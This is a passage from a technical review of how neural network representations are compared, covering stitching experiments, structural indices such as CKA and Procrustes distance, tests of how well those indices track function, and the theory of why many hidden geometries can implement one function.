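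The difference matters because networks often learn shortcuts, which are features that predict the answer in the training data but not elsewhere. A network that identifies cows by the grass around them will fail on a photograph of a cow on a beach. A similarity index misses an important difference if it can't distinguish this network from one that has learned what cows look like.

### Colour and shape

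MNIST is a standard set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. Smith and colleagues gave each digit its own background colour, such as red for every 0 and green for every 1. In these matched images, either the colour or the shape is enough to identify the digit.

They then trained residual networks on altered versions of the images. The digit network learned to identify the digit when the background colour was random, and the colour network learned to identify the colour when the digit was random. A colour-only network was trained on plain patches of colour, with no digits.

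Stitching layers were fitted at five positions by task loss matching on the matched images, with the digit network as the receiver. The digit network by itself classifies 97.8% of these images correctly. With the colour network or the colour-only network as the source, accuracy was higher at every position and reached 99.9% at the first. By the usual standard, a network that relies on colour is therefore fully compatible with one that relies on shape.

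The colour network might pass on the shape of the digit without using it, which would explain this result. The baseline is also easy to beat, since even untrained sources with random weights beat it, though by less than the colour networks did. The result also varied with the architecture. In a much smaller convolutional network, a source trained on colour patches beat the receiver's 88.2% at the two deeper positions, with about 98% and 97%, but reached only about 77% at each of the two shallower ones.

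### Images without digits

To rule out leaked shape information, Smith and colleagues fitted and tested the stitching layer on plain patches of colour with no digits. The source was the colour-only network, and the receiver was now a network trained on ordinary greyscale MNIST. They counted the output "0" as correct for red, "1" for green and so on. The stitched network was 100% accurate at every stitching position, compared with the receiver's own 99.0% on MNIST.

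The images contained no information about shape, so none could have reached the receiver. But the two percentages are for different tasks, and telling ten colours apart is very easy. An untrained source also gave 100% at every position. The experiment therefore shows that stitching can succeed without the kind of information the receiver learned to use, but training the source did not contribute to that success.

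Bansal and colleagues had used untrained sources as a control, and by that standard we should not read much into the score here. Smith and colleagues reply that the control was a check on one architecture, not a condition for using stitching. They think successful stitching from untrained sources strengthens their case, because the stitching layer and the receiver together act as "a complex but fixed probe" of whatever the source provides.

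Next they replaced the source network with artificial activations that came from no image. For each of the ten labels, they drew a random vector the size of the activations at the cut, then made 6,000 training examples by adding a little noise to it. They made new test examples from the same ten vectors in the same way. The artificial activations stitched into the digit network with full compatibility. In VGG19, a deep network without the shortcut connections of a residual network, digit receivers again did well, but scores for colour receivers varied widely between runs.

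### Larger networks

The same group ran similar tests on ResNet-50, a larger residual network. One pairing used artificial clusters for all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Another paired a source given photographs from ten ImageNet classes with a receiver trained to recognise ten bird species from spectrograms of their songs. (The paper's text reverses these roles, but its baselines fit this direction.) The last two pairings involved Stylized ImageNet, a version of ImageNet in which local texture no longer predicts the class, so a network has to rely on shape. Networks trained on ordinary ImageNet tend to rely on texture.

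The table gives the percentage of correct first answers at six positions, from the shallowest to the one just before the final classifier.

| Source → receiver | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustered noise → ImageNet | 4.77 | 4.11 | 96.59 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 76.13 |
| ImageNet (ten classes) → birdsong | 15.40 | 19.00 | 25.00 | 46.20 | 75.60 | 88.40 | 77.98 |
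| ImageNet → Stylized ImageNet | 58.39 | 58.61 | 61.53 | 65.31 | 70.43 | 74.34 | 60.18 |
| Stylized ImageNet → ImageNet | 10.61 | 11.23 | 17.60 | 30.26 | 45.45 | 49.17 | 76.13 |

The stitched networks are tested on the source's data, while the baseline is the receiver's accuracy on its own task. For the Stylized receiver, Smith and colleagues instead used its accuracy on ordinary photographs (60.18%) as the baseline, because it is higher than its accuracy on stylized ones (56.18%).

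The birdsong result is less striking than it looks, because it beats the baseline only at the last position, where all that remains of the receiver is a linear classifier. If the stitching layer multiplies the activations by *M* and the classifier multiplies them by *W*, together they multiply them by *MW*. As long as the columns of *W* are linearly independent, *MW* can be any matrix *V* of the right size, since we can set *M* = *VW*⁺. Stitching at this position can therefore produce the same classifiers as a linear probe on the source, whatever the receiver has learned. The 88.40% shows that an ImageNet network's last layer separates ten ImageNet classes well, and almost any other ten-class receiver would have done as well as the birdsong one.

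This can't explain the noise result, which is already 96.59% at the third position, where the activations must still pass through several of the receiver's blocks.

The Stylized pairing works in only one direction. An ImageNet source beats the Stylized receiver's baseline from the third position on, but a Stylized source never comes close to the ImageNet receiver's baseline. Smith and colleagues think this is because the Stylized network is less accurate on its own task and so separates the classes less well. The two directions also use different test images, and the stylized ones are much harder. Without stitching, the ImageNet network classifies only 7.15% of them correctly, and even the worst stitch does better.

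### Shifting the labels

In another test, Smith and colleagues stitched a greyscale MNIST network to itself but shifted every label by one, so that the correct output for an image of a 7 was "8". The stitched network matched the original's accuracy when the stitch was at later positions, but not at early ones. Shifting the labels by other amounts gave similar results.

A high score is reasonable here, since the source and the receiver come from the same network. But the network must represent a 7 and an 8 differently to tell them apart, and the stitching layer easily turned one representation into the other. Successful stitching therefore doesn't require an activation to represent the same thing in the source and the receiver.

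### Why clusters are enough

Smith and colleagues put these successes down largely to clustering by class, and a short derivation shows how this could be enough.

Suppose there are *k* classes, and the source's mean activations for them are *m*₁, …, *m*ₖ. Let *p*₁, …, *p*ₖ be any points that the receiver classifies in the way we want, such as its usual mean activation for each class. We need a matrix *M* and a shift *b* such that

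*m*ᵢ*M* + *b* = *p*ᵢ for every *i*

Subtracting the first equation from each of the others leaves

(*m*ᵢ − *m*₁)*M* = *p*ᵢ − *p*₁ for *i* = 2, …, *k*

If the differences *m*ᵢ − *m*₁ are linearly independent, a matrix can map them to any vectors we choose, so *M* exists. Setting *b* = *p*₁ − *m*₁*M* satisfies the first equation too. Points whose differences are linearly independent in this way are called affinely independent. Three points are affinely independent if they don't lie on one line, and *k* points need at least *k* − 1 dimensions. Random points are almost always affinely independent if there are enough dimensions.

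For example, suppose a source with two neurons separates three birdsongs, with means (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The receiver classifies (5, 1) as a truck, (2, 7) as a cat and (−3, 4) as a ship. The matrix with rows (−3, 6) and (−8, 3), followed by the shift (5, 1), maps each song to a different picture class. A different matrix and shift could pair the songs and pictures in any other order, which is what happens when the labels are shifted. But a fourth song with mean (1, 1) would have to land at (−6, 10), however the receiver classifies that point, because two dimensions allow at most three affinely independent means.

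If an activation differs from its class mean by *e*, the matrix maps it to *p*ᵢ + *eM*, which the receiver will still classify correctly if *eM* is small. Means that lie close together need a matrix that stretches more, which also magnifies *e*. The stitched network's accuracy therefore depends on how wide the clusters are compared with the distances between them.

Smith and colleagues tested this by widening the noise clusters for an MNIST receiver cut before its third block. Accuracy was 99.7% at a noise level of 0.5, 97.3% at 0.9 and 96.0% at 1.0. The receiver's own accuracy was 98%, so whether the noise counted as compatible depended only on the width of the clusters. They also found noise easier to stitch when there were fewer clusters, as the derivation suggests. With two clusters, the ImageNet receiver reached 100% after one epoch.

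The derivation is exact only where the stitching layer can transform the whole activation at once, as it can just before the final classifier. Earlier in the network, a 1×1 convolution has to apply the same map at every position in the grid. Before the second block of their smaller residual network, the activations have 64 channels on a 7×7 grid. Ten classes have 490 mean vectors, one per class at each grid position, but no more than 65 of them can be affinely independent, so the map can't send them all to arbitrary targets. Stitching succeeded there anyway, presumably because the receiver can classify an image correctly even when the activations at many grid positions are wrong. The restriction may help explain why noise failed at the first two stitching positions in ImageNet, although Smith and colleagues think longer training might have fixed that.

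### Other ways of fitting the map

Direct matching seems to have this problem too, even though it passed the self-check that task loss matching often failed. Athanasiadis and colleagues trained a source network on CIFAR-10 images with added coloured pixels that gave away the class. On ordinary CIFAR-10 images, this network did little better than guessing. They then stitched it into a normal CIFAR-10 network, using images with the added pixels. At deep positions, the stitched network agreed closely with the receiver's own network, whether they fitted the map to the labels, to the receiver's outputs or by direct matching.

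The derivation makes this less surprising. If the map can send each cluster to the receiver's usual mean for that class, the activations may look fairly normal and also lead to the right answer. This failure is therefore different from the one Balogh and Jelasity found, and keeping the activations normal would not be enough to prevent it. A modified test that accounts for which images the source cannot distinguish separates these networks.

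A stitched network can even rely on a feature that neither of the original networks used. In a second experiment by Athanasiadis and colleagues, neither the source nor the receiver was trained on data with the coloured pixels, but the stitching layer still learned to use them with every fitting method.

### Does a higher score mean a better representation?

Bansal and colleagues take a score above the baseline as a sign of a better representation. Smith and colleagues tested this by swapping the source and the receiver. The table gives accuracy on the matched images, with the cut before the first block. The matched network was trained on those images.

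| Network | On its own | As the source, with the digit network as receiver | As the receiver, with the digit network as source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched | 99.9% | 99.9% | 98.1% |
| Digit | 97.8% | 99.5% | 99.6% |
| Colour | 100% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Colour-only | 68.6% | 99.9% | 98.5% |

Using the colour-only network as the source raises the digit network's accuracy from 97.8% to 99.9%, which would imply that the colour-only network has the better representation. But using the digit network as the source raises the colour-only network's accuracy from 68.6% to 98.5%, which would imply the opposite. Smith and colleagues say that swapping also beat the baseline for the colour and matched networks at some positions, but at this position the colour network only tied with the baseline and the matched network lost accuracy.

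Stitching the digit network to itself raised its accuracy from 97.8% to 99.5%. Both sides of this stitch use the same representation, so the gain must have come from fitting an extra layer on the matched images. This fitting accounts for 1.7 of the 2.1 points that the colour-only source appeared to add.

This is weaker evidence against the original claim than it might seem, because the digit and colour-only receivers had not trained on the matched images, so the stitching layer could help just by adapting them to new data. Bansal and colleagues mostly stitched into receivers that had trained on the test task, where such adaptation could help less. A better baseline would be the receiver stitched to itself, as in Mai and colleagues' control.

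### What the noise has in common with the images

A defender of stitching can reply that the noise did carry information. Smith and colleagues built one cluster for each label, so an activation's cluster reveals the correct answer almost perfectly. If they had assigned labels at random within a single cloud of points, no map could have classified new points better than chance. The artificial activations and the receiver's normal ones share information about the task, even though they share none about the input. Stitching therefore gave the right result as a measure of whether usable task information is present.

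This is partly a disagreement over what similarity means. Smith and colleagues count two representations as similar only if they capture the same information, meaning the same patterns in the input. Csiszárik and colleagues asked whether a receiver can achieve its task using the source's activations. In the noise and birdsong experiments, the receiver isn't doing its own task, because its outputs have been arbitrarily paired with other things. Those experiments demonstrate well what a fitted map can do, but few people would compare such networks in practice.

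The coloured digits and the coloured pixels are more worrying because they could easily mislead a researcher. The source and the receiver classify the same images into the same classes, and a researcher couldn't tell from the score that they rely on different features.

Smith and colleagues also give an example that doesn't depend on labels. An autoencoder has an encoder that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and a decoder that reconstructs the image from those numbers. They joined an encoder trained on pictures of clothing to a decoder trained on digits. To fit the map, they paired compressed clothing with compressed digits to minimize the total distance between pairs. The output looked like digits, but this is weak evidence because a decoder trained only on digits will probably produce something like a digit whenever its input is in the usual range.

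### Claims that networks converge

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) cites successful stitching as evidence that networks are converging on a shared representation of reality. Smith and colleagues "strongly disagree" that this could explain their own results, since it's hard to see what view of reality photographs, birdsong and random noise would have in common. They don't claim that the hypothesis is false. Networks that had converged should stitch together well, but successful stitching can also occur without convergence.

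This is consistent with theory. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) bounds the error after stitching in terms of kernel alignment, a family of structural measures that includes CKA. Good alignment therefore limits the stitching error, but the bound doesn't let us infer good alignment from a low stitching error.

Stitching results are better evidence when the stitched network has to distinguish many things. A source with *d* dimensions can have at most *d* + 1 affinely independent class means, so the map can't freely arrange many more things than that. If the network still has to distinguish that many, the two representations must already agree to some extent on how they are arranged. Ten image classes are far too few to require such agreement. Huh and colleagues also cite work in which a single linear map from a vision model to a language model was enough for captioning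 images and answering questions about them. That probably requires many more distinctions, although the language model may fill in a lot from a few recognised objects. Another method they cite describes each input by its similarity to other inputs, without fitting a map, so the argument about affine maps doesn't apply to it. This method allowed an encoder trained on English to work with a decoder trained on French.

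Researchers still use stitching to argue for convergence. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, studied models that predict how a scene will change after an action. They joined models built on different image encoders and found that several of the hybrids could still plan well. Clustering is a less likely explanation here, because planning isn't a matter of sorting inputs into a few classes. But the joining layers were small nonlinear networks, which can do more than an affine map, so a comparison with untrained sources is more important.

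Huh and colleagues' main evidence is structural, so these problems with stitching don't affect it. They measured how many of an input's nearest neighbours two models share, and found more overlap between more capable models. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) dispute this evidence in *Back into Plato's Cave*. They used the same measure to compare a vision model with a language model. The average overlap among the ten nearest neighbours was 13.5% when they searched 1,024 image–caption pairs, but only 0.8% when they searched 15 million. They concluded that the models share broad categories but not finer structure.

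*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) attributes the drop at least partly to keeping the number of neighbours fixed, since a point's ten nearest neighbours are much closer to it among 15 million points than among 1,024. Koepke and colleagues themselves found that agreement held steady when the neighbourhood grew in proportion to the data. Stitched classifiers may need only agreement on broad categories, because an affine map can then bring the matching clusters together even if the models arrange the inputs within each category quite differently.

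## How well structural measures track function

A researcher might use structural indices instead of stitching because stitching can succeed between networks that use different information. People usually compare activations to learn something about what networks do, but the formulas for CKA, PWCCA and Procrustes distance don't include any measure of this. *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence* (2024) uses a central criterion that differences in behaviour should correspond to differences in internal similarity. Ding and colleagues devised a way to measure this correspondence in 2021.

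### Sensitivity and specificity

A good index should respond to changes that affect how useful a representation is and ignore changes that don't. Ding and colleagues call these properties sensitivity and specificity. Their test needs a set of representations and a score for how well each one functions, usually linear probe accuracy.

They take the representation with the highest accuracy as the reference. For each of the others, they work out how far its accuracy falls short of the reference's, and how far away the index places it. If the index tracks function, the two lists should put the representations in much the same order. Suppose the reference has a probe accuracy of 90%:

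| Representation | Probe accuracy | Shortfall | Distance from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 2 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 85% | 5 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 80% | 10 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 60% | 30 | 0.6 |

These four representations form six pairs. The shortfall and the distance give the same order for five pairs and opposite orders for representations 2 and 3. Kendall's *τ* is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in opposite orders, so here it is 5/6 − 1/6, or about 0.67. A value of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

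The reference has to be a good representation because two poor ones can have the same accuracy but make quite different mistakes. We also shouldn't expect *τ* to reach 1, since a probe measures only one aspect of what a representation can do.

### The original results

Most of the original experiments used BERT, a family of Transformer encoders for text. Ding and colleagues began with two informal checks. To test specificity, they compared five pairs of BERT models that differed only in their random initialization. Under PWCCA, layer 7 of one model was farther from layer 7 of the other than from any other layer in its own network, so changing the initialization affected the distance more than even a large change in depth. CKA did better, placing the other model's layer 7 closer than layers 4 and 10 of the same network. Under Procrustes distance, the other model's layer 7 was closer only than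 layers four or five steps away.

The sensitivity test deleted principal components from BERT's last layer, starting with those that account for the least variance. A probe on the full layer classified film reviews as positive or negative with 80% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. A deletion counted as detected once the measured distance between the reduced layer and the original exceeded the usual distance between networks trained identically except for the random seed.

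| Index | Components deleted before detection | Probe accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes | about 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

CKA therefore did not detect the loss of most of the information the probe could use. This is consistent with its formula, which gives the most weight to the directions of largest variance.

The correlations gave a similar picture. In the table, each value is Kendall's *τ*.

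| What varies | Measure of function | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random start and depth | Probe for sentiment | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| Random start and deleted components | Probe for sentiment | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| Fine-tuning run | Accuracy on sentences designed to defeat a shortcut | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning runs | Accuracy on antonyms | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
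| Pretraining and fine-tuning runs | Accuracy on numerical reasoning | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

Procrustes distance was always close to the best index, so Ding and colleagues recommended it as a baseline. No index did well in the last two rows. The indices also did poorly on residual networks trained from different initializations, where function was measured by accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images and *τ* was at most 0.06.

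The third row complicates the idea of specificity. The fine-tuned models performed about equally well on ordinary sentences, but their accuracy on the unusual ones ranged from 0 to nearly 60%. The indices detected some of this difference from activations on ordinary sentences alone. Random starts can therefore lead to real differences in function, which an index would miss if it ignored the effects of random starts entirely.

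### The test repeated on image classifiers

Balogh and Jelasity repeated both tests on residual networks and vision transformers. They trained ten networks of each kind on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, and five of each kind on ImageNet. For the sensitivity test, they reduced each of the later blocks step by step to a single direction of variation. The specificity test covered every block of every network. In both tests, they measured function by probe accuracy.

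In the table, the first number in each cell is Kendall's *τ* for sensitivity and the second is *τ* for specificity. "None" means the correlation was not statistically significant.

| Networks | CKA | PWCCA | Procrustes | Direct matching, structural | Direct matching, functional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, residual | 0.57 / 0.86 | 0.63 / 0.73 | 0.55 / 0.77 | 0.66 / 0.88 | 0.79 / 0.86 |
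| CIFAR-10, transformer | 0.49 / 0.72 | 0.83 / 0.65 | 0.73 / 0.53 | 0.79 / 0.66 | 0.74 / 0.78 |
| SVHN, residual | 0.69 / 0.93 | 0.69 / 0.76 | 0.57 / 0.93 | 0.71 / 0.90 | 0.76 / 0.89 |
| SVHN, transformer | 0.70 / 0.71 | 0.62 / 0.30 | 0.70 / none | 0.72 / 0.29 | 0.67 / 0.74 |
| ImageNet, residual | 0.78 / 0.84 | 0.83 / 0.66 | 0.67 / 0.60 | 0.66 / none | 0.81 / 0.86 |
| ImageNet, transformer | 0.59 / 0.71 | 0.84 / 0.45 | 0.64 / 0.50 | 0.77 / 0.49 | 0.78 / 0.79 |

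Balogh and Jelasity conclude that CKA has poor sensitivity, as Ding and colleagues had found. "Uneven" might be fairer, since CKA ranked last for two of the three sets of transformers but second for the other. PWCCA had the highest sensitivity in three rows of their table but often had low specificity. The results for Procrustes distance differed most clearly from the earlier ones. Its specificity ranged from 0.93 down to 0, which undermines the case for using it as a default. Functional direct matching was the most consistent measure, with sensitivity between 0.67 and 0.81 and specificity between 0.74 and 0.89.

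Some of these numbers are doubtful. The specificity results for CIFAR-10 transformers are the same in the published version, but four of the five also appear, down to the *p*-values, in the detailed sensitivity results for one block of the SVHN residual networks. A *p*-value depends on how many representations enter the test, and these *p*-values fit the 120 representations in the specificity test (twelve blocks in ten networks), not the 130 in the sensitivity test (thirteen versions of one block in ten networks). The specificity row is therefore probably right, and the sensitivity averages for SVHN residual networks are probably wrong for every index except structural direct matching. The last two blocks of the CIFAR-10 residual networks also have identical sensitivity results for PWCCA and for Procrustes distance, which also looks like an error. Neither problem affects the lowest and highest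 values for functional direct matching.

Balogh and Jelasity also prepared the data differently for different indices. For CKA, they flattened all of an image's activations into one row, while for PWCCA and Procrustes distance they gave each grid position or token its own row. Their transformers for small images have 64 patch tokens and one class token, and the probe uses only the class token. Procrustes distance therefore depended almost entirely on tokens that the probe did not use, which may explain some of its low specificity on transformers. However, CKA also included those tokens and performed better.

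### One accuracy against another

Functional direct matching has a built-in advantage in this test. Its score is the accuracy of a stitched network, and the test compares that score with the accuracy of a probe on the same classes. Any change that removes information about the classes will tend to lower both accuracies.

The structural version of direct matching fits the same kind of map as the functional version but scores it by distance instead of accuracy. Its specificity dropped to 0.29 for SVHN transformers and to zero for ImageNet residual networks, compared with 0.74 and 0.86 for the functional version. The functional version's steadier specificity seems to come more from measuring accuracy than from how the map is fitted.

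The agreement isn't automatic, however. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the correlation was lower after the last block of a residual network than after any of the three before it. We might expect it to be highest there, because stitching after the last block produces a linear classifier on the source's activations, much like a probe. Still, these results are better evidence that direct matching can measure how much class information survives than that it measures similarity in general.

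Probe accuracy is also an imperfect measure of function. A network that recognises digits by shape and one that recognises them by colour might be equally accurate, and the test would count them as functionally the same. An index that correctly distinguished them would therefore score worse on the test.

A probe measures the information available in a layer, which may differ from the information the rest of the network uses. In *Does Representation Similarity Capture Function Similarity?*, Hayne, Jung and Carter (2024) disabled groups of units and measured how much this harmed the network's own performance and how much it reduced what a linear decoder could read from the layer. Every index they tested tracked the effect on the decoder more closely than the effect on the network's performance. Procrustes distance and CKA did better on average than regularised versions of CCA, but their advantage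 was smaller for network performance. Tests based on probes may therefore overstate how well structural indices track function, especially Procrustes distance and CKA.

Athanasiadis and colleagues compared CKA with stitching scores on images generated so that the source network represents them the same way as ordinary test images. The two measures could differ considerably on these images.

### Changing CKA without changing the output

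Another way to test the link is to hold function fixed and see how far the index can move. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, proved what happens when we copy a representation and shift some of the inputs' activations a long way in one direction. As the shift grows, linear CKA between the original and the copy approaches

*ρ*/(1 − *ρ*) · ‖*m*‖² / *s* · √*d*

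Here *ρ* is the share of inputs in the shifted group, *m* is the group's mean activation before the shift (with the whole representation centred), and *s* is the average squared length of an activation. The participation ratio *d* estimates how many directions the activations vary along.

For layer *A* in the earlier example, shifting only the first input gives *ρ* = 1/4, ‖*m*‖² = 1, *s* = 1 and *d* = 2. The limit is 1/3 · √2, or about 0.47, although three of the four inputs haven't moved. Larger data sets make this much worse. With 10,000 inputs, a participation ratio of 100 and one shifted input of average length, the limit is about 0.001.

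Shifting some of a layer's representations has no effect on a later layer whose weights are orthogonal to the direction of the shift. Davari and colleagues also show that a whole class can be moved away from the others so that the same linear classifier still separates them with the same margins. When they did this in a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, CKA between the original and shifted representations fell to nearly 0, while one classifier remained over 90% accurate on both. Moving a single image's representation had a similar effect but required a much larger distance.

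They suggest using Procrustes distance, among other measures, alongside CKA, but it does not protect against outliers. In the example with 10,000 inputs, the same reasoning gives a squared unit-norm distance of about 1.98, where the maximum is 2. The distant point accounts for nearly all the variance in the copy, so rescaling shrinks the other 9,999 points to almost zero.

Davari and colleagues then retrained a network to produce whatever CKA scores they chose. One part of the training objective kept the network's outputs close to the original's, while the other pushed the grid of CKA scores between all its layers towards a target.

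| Target | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|
| None (original network) | 85.9% |
| High CKA between the first and last layers | 85.4% |
| High CKA between all layers | 85.5% |
| Low CKA between all layers | 85.4% |

Training could make the grid of CKA values between layers resemble a Christmas tree or a carrot, with accuracy still above 85%. In the network with high CKA between all layers, training had moved the last hidden layer's representations of some images from a single class far from the rest, much as the theorem suggests.

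This manipulation is stronger than that of Csiszárik and colleagues, who lowered CKA by adjusting only a stitching layer. But retraining changed weights throughout the network, so each layer may now do a different part of the computation. The experiment shows that a network's outputs constrain its CKA scores very little, but not that the scores misdescribe the new activations.

We also don't know how often ordinary training produces such shifts. Davari and colleagues say that many applications may never encounter them, and that they don't aim to discredit CKA. They mention one naturally occurring case, in which a few dominant images caused the high CKA that earlier work had found between the later layers of very large networks. They advise the most caution when researchers don't know or control how a network was trained, as with models downloaded from the internet.

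High scores can also be misleading. Davari and colleagues compared a network trained on CIFAR-10 with an untrained one and with one that had memorised random labels. The early layers had high CKA in both comparisons, although their filters looked very different and probes showed that they were not equally useful. Bansal and colleagues found that stitching scores are also high for the early layers of untrained networks.

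### A wider set of tests

The ReSi benchmark of Klabunde and colleagues is much broader, with 14 architectures and seven data sets of images, text and graphs (networks of linked items). Two of its six tests use differences in accuracy or in individual predictions, and the other four use constructed cases. For example, one compares models trained on true labels with models trained on random ones, and another checks whether layers become less similar the farther apart they are. Every test except the layer test uses only the final hidden layer.

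No index was best in every domain. Linear CKA ranked first for language, eighth for vision and eleventh for graphs. Jaccard similarity, which few researchers use, was best for vision. It compares only which inputs are near neighbours in each representation. Procrustes distance was always in the top half, which is better than Balogh and Jelasity's tests would suggest.

Some of the links between structural and functional measures are weak, which the overall rankings don't show. In the table, results before the slash are for a residual network trained on 100 ImageNet classes, and those after it are for BERT on film reviews.

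| Index | Correlation with accuracy difference | Correlation with prediction difference | Separating models by shortcut use |
|---|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.36 / −0.06 | 0.30 / 0.48 | 1.00 / 0.38 |
| Procrustes | 0.21 / −0.14 | 0.24 / 0.40 | 1.00 / 0.43 |
| PWCCA | −0.02 / −0.33 | 0.13 / −0.32 | 0.99 / 0.32 |
| Jaccard | −0.11 / 0.17 | 0.36 / 0.54 | 1.00 / 0.64 |

The first two columns give Spearman correlations, which compare ranks, as Kendall's *τ* does. These correlations are low partly because the models differ only in their random starts, so there is little variation in accuracy to track. A negative value means models with more similar activations tended to differ more in function.

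The last column shows how well each index separates networks that rely on different features. Klabunde and colleagues trained groups of models on data with an added feature that revealed the label always, sometimes or never. They then recorded activations on data where the added feature was random. A score of 1.00 means that every pair of models from the same group was more similar than every pair from different groups. All four indices separated the image classifiers almost perfectly, whereas a good stitching score could not separate networks that relied on colour from networks that relied on shape.

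The random features make this test easier, though, because a model that relies on the shortcut will group the test images by the shortcut, while the other models group them by what the images show. If the shortcut always matched the class, both kinds of model would group the images the same way, and their activations might look much more alike. None of the indices separated the BERT models well.

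### Broad categories and individual images

A structural score depends on the inputs as well as on the networks. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) examined how well similarities between models on one data set carry over to another, and found that this depended mainly on what the models had been trained to do, and less on their architecture or size.

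*Dogs aren't Cars* (2026), a workshop paper, argues that CKA mixes up two networks' agreement on which images belong to the same category with their agreement on how images within a category relate to one another. When the images span many categories, the first kind of agreement dominates, and CKA mostly reflects that both networks can do the task.

CKA can be high even when half the variance in each network is unrelated to the other network. Suppose two networks place ten categories in the same arrangement, and this accounts for half the variance in each, spread evenly over nine directions. The other half is variation within categories, spread evenly over 90 further directions and unrelated between the networks. CKA depends on squared variances, so the shared part contributes 9·(0.5/9)², or about 0.028, and the unrelated part only 90·(0.5/90)², or about 0.003. With enough images, CKA is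 0.028/(0.028 + 0.003), or about 0.91. If all the images came from a single category, CKA would fall to 0.

The experiments in *Dogs aren’t Cars* support the same conclusion. The vision models with the lowest capacity agreed most under CKA. The paper suggests that such models lack the capacity for idiosyncratic representations and rely on the categories that any competent classifier must separate. Restricting the images to dog breeds revealed disagreements between architectures that the broader set had hidden.

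## Why structure and function can differ in principle

Better structural indices might track function more closely, but two theoretical papers explain why none could track it perfectly. Braun and colleagues work out every solution of a simple network and find that many different hidden layers support the same function. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, by Antonio Almudévar and Alfonso Ortega (2026), defines both functional and structural similarity in terms of information. Its formula for stitching helps explain how a different layer can score as more similar to a given layer than that layer does to itself.

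### Every solution of a small network

In a network with two layers of weights and no nonlinear functions, the hidden activations are *H* = *XW*₁ and the outputs are *HW*₂, where *X* holds the inputs, one per row. Replacing *W*₁ with *W*₁*G* and *W*₂ with *G*⁻¹*W*₂, for any invertible matrix *G*, changes the hidden activations to *HG* but not the outputs. Tripling one neuron's activations and dividing its outgoing weights by three, as in the earlier example of layers *A* and *B*, is one such change.

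Further solutions exist because a hidden layer can also carry information that the task doesn't need. Some directions in the inputs vary across the training data without affecting the targets, and the hidden layer can respond to them as long as *W*₂ cancels them out. Braun and colleagues derive exact formulas for four classes of solution. All four reach the lowest possible training error, and three also minimise something else. In the table, the size of a matrix is the sum of its squared entries.

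| Class | What it also minimises | Hidden geometry |
|---|---|---|
| General linear solutions | Nothing | Almost arbitrary |
| Least-squares solutions | Size of *W*₁*W*₂ | Almost arbitrary |
| Minimum representation-norm solutions | Size of *H* plus size of *W*₂ | Fixed |
| Minimum weight-norm solutions | Size of *W*₁ plus size of *W*₂ | Fixed |

The hidden geometry here is *HH*ᵀ, the matrix of dot products between the inputs' hidden activations, which CKA also uses. In the last two classes, the training data determine this matrix completely, so the activations can differ only by a rotation or reflection. Braun and colleagues call these representations task-specific. In the first two classes, the matrix depends on an arbitrary choice of weights, and they call the representations task-agnostic.

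The difference appears in a task in which a network learns where 16 items, such as a pea, belong in a hierarchy of categories. Each input is a random vector, so the inputs contain no information about the hierarchy. One task-agnostic solution gets every answer right with hidden activations that form a picture of an elephant. In the minimum representation-norm solution, items closer in the hierarchy have more similar representations. In the minimum weight-norm solution, similarity also depends on chance resemblances between the input vectors. Two networks can therefore compute the same function, each with a fixed geometry, and still represent the items differently.

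Braun and colleagues also let networks drift at random among the solutions of a small task and used linear regression to predict one network's hidden activations from another's. The class of each solution affected the fit more than whether the two networks computed the same function. Task-agnostic layers were the best predictors, even of networks with a different function, partly because the task had only four training inputs. A task-agnostic layer can give those inputs four linearly independent rows of activations, enough to fit any target exactly. A task-specific layer had at most two, because the task had two outputs.

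### Noise in the inputs and noise in the weights

Trained networks often have similar hidden layers, which is puzzling if many different ones can implement the same function. Perhaps some representations work better than others. Braun and colleagues tested three possible advantages: lower error on new data, robustness to input noise and robustness to weight noise.

Neither generalisation to new inputs nor robustness to input noise favours a particular hidden geometry. The network's response to any input, new or noisy, depends only on the product of its weight matrices, *W*₁*W*₂, and many different hidden representations are compatible with the same product. Robustness to input noise does select the least-squares solutions, because they have the smallest product, but their hidden geometry is still almost arbitrary.

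Noise in the weights has a different effect. Errors in *W*₂ multiply the hidden activations, so they do more damage when the activations are large. Errors in *W*₁ pass through *W*₂, so they do more damage when *W*₂ is large. If the noise in each layer has a suitable variance, the expected loss grows in proportion to

‖*H*‖² + ‖*W*₂‖²

plus a constant. This is the quantity that minimum representation-norm solutions minimise. Multiplying a neuron's activations by *c* multiplies its share of the first term by *c*² and divides its share of the second by *c*², so only one value of *c* is best. Rotating the hidden layer changes neither term. Robustness to weight noise therefore fixes the geometry and leaves only rotations and reflections free.

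Suppose a network has to reproduce the four inputs (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). With *A* as its hidden layer, the sum of the squared activations and squared output weights is 4 + 2 = 6. With *B*, it is 20 + 1.11 ≈ 21.1. Shrinking *A*'s activations to 84% of their size gives the lowest possible sum, about 5.66. Input noise adds the same error to the output with either layer, because *W*₁*W*₂ is the same.

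Braun and colleagues suggest that networks, and perhaps brains, come to share representations because some aspect of learning favours robust weights. They describe this as a bias of particular learning systems and don't claim it holds in general.

### Elephants in a digit classifier

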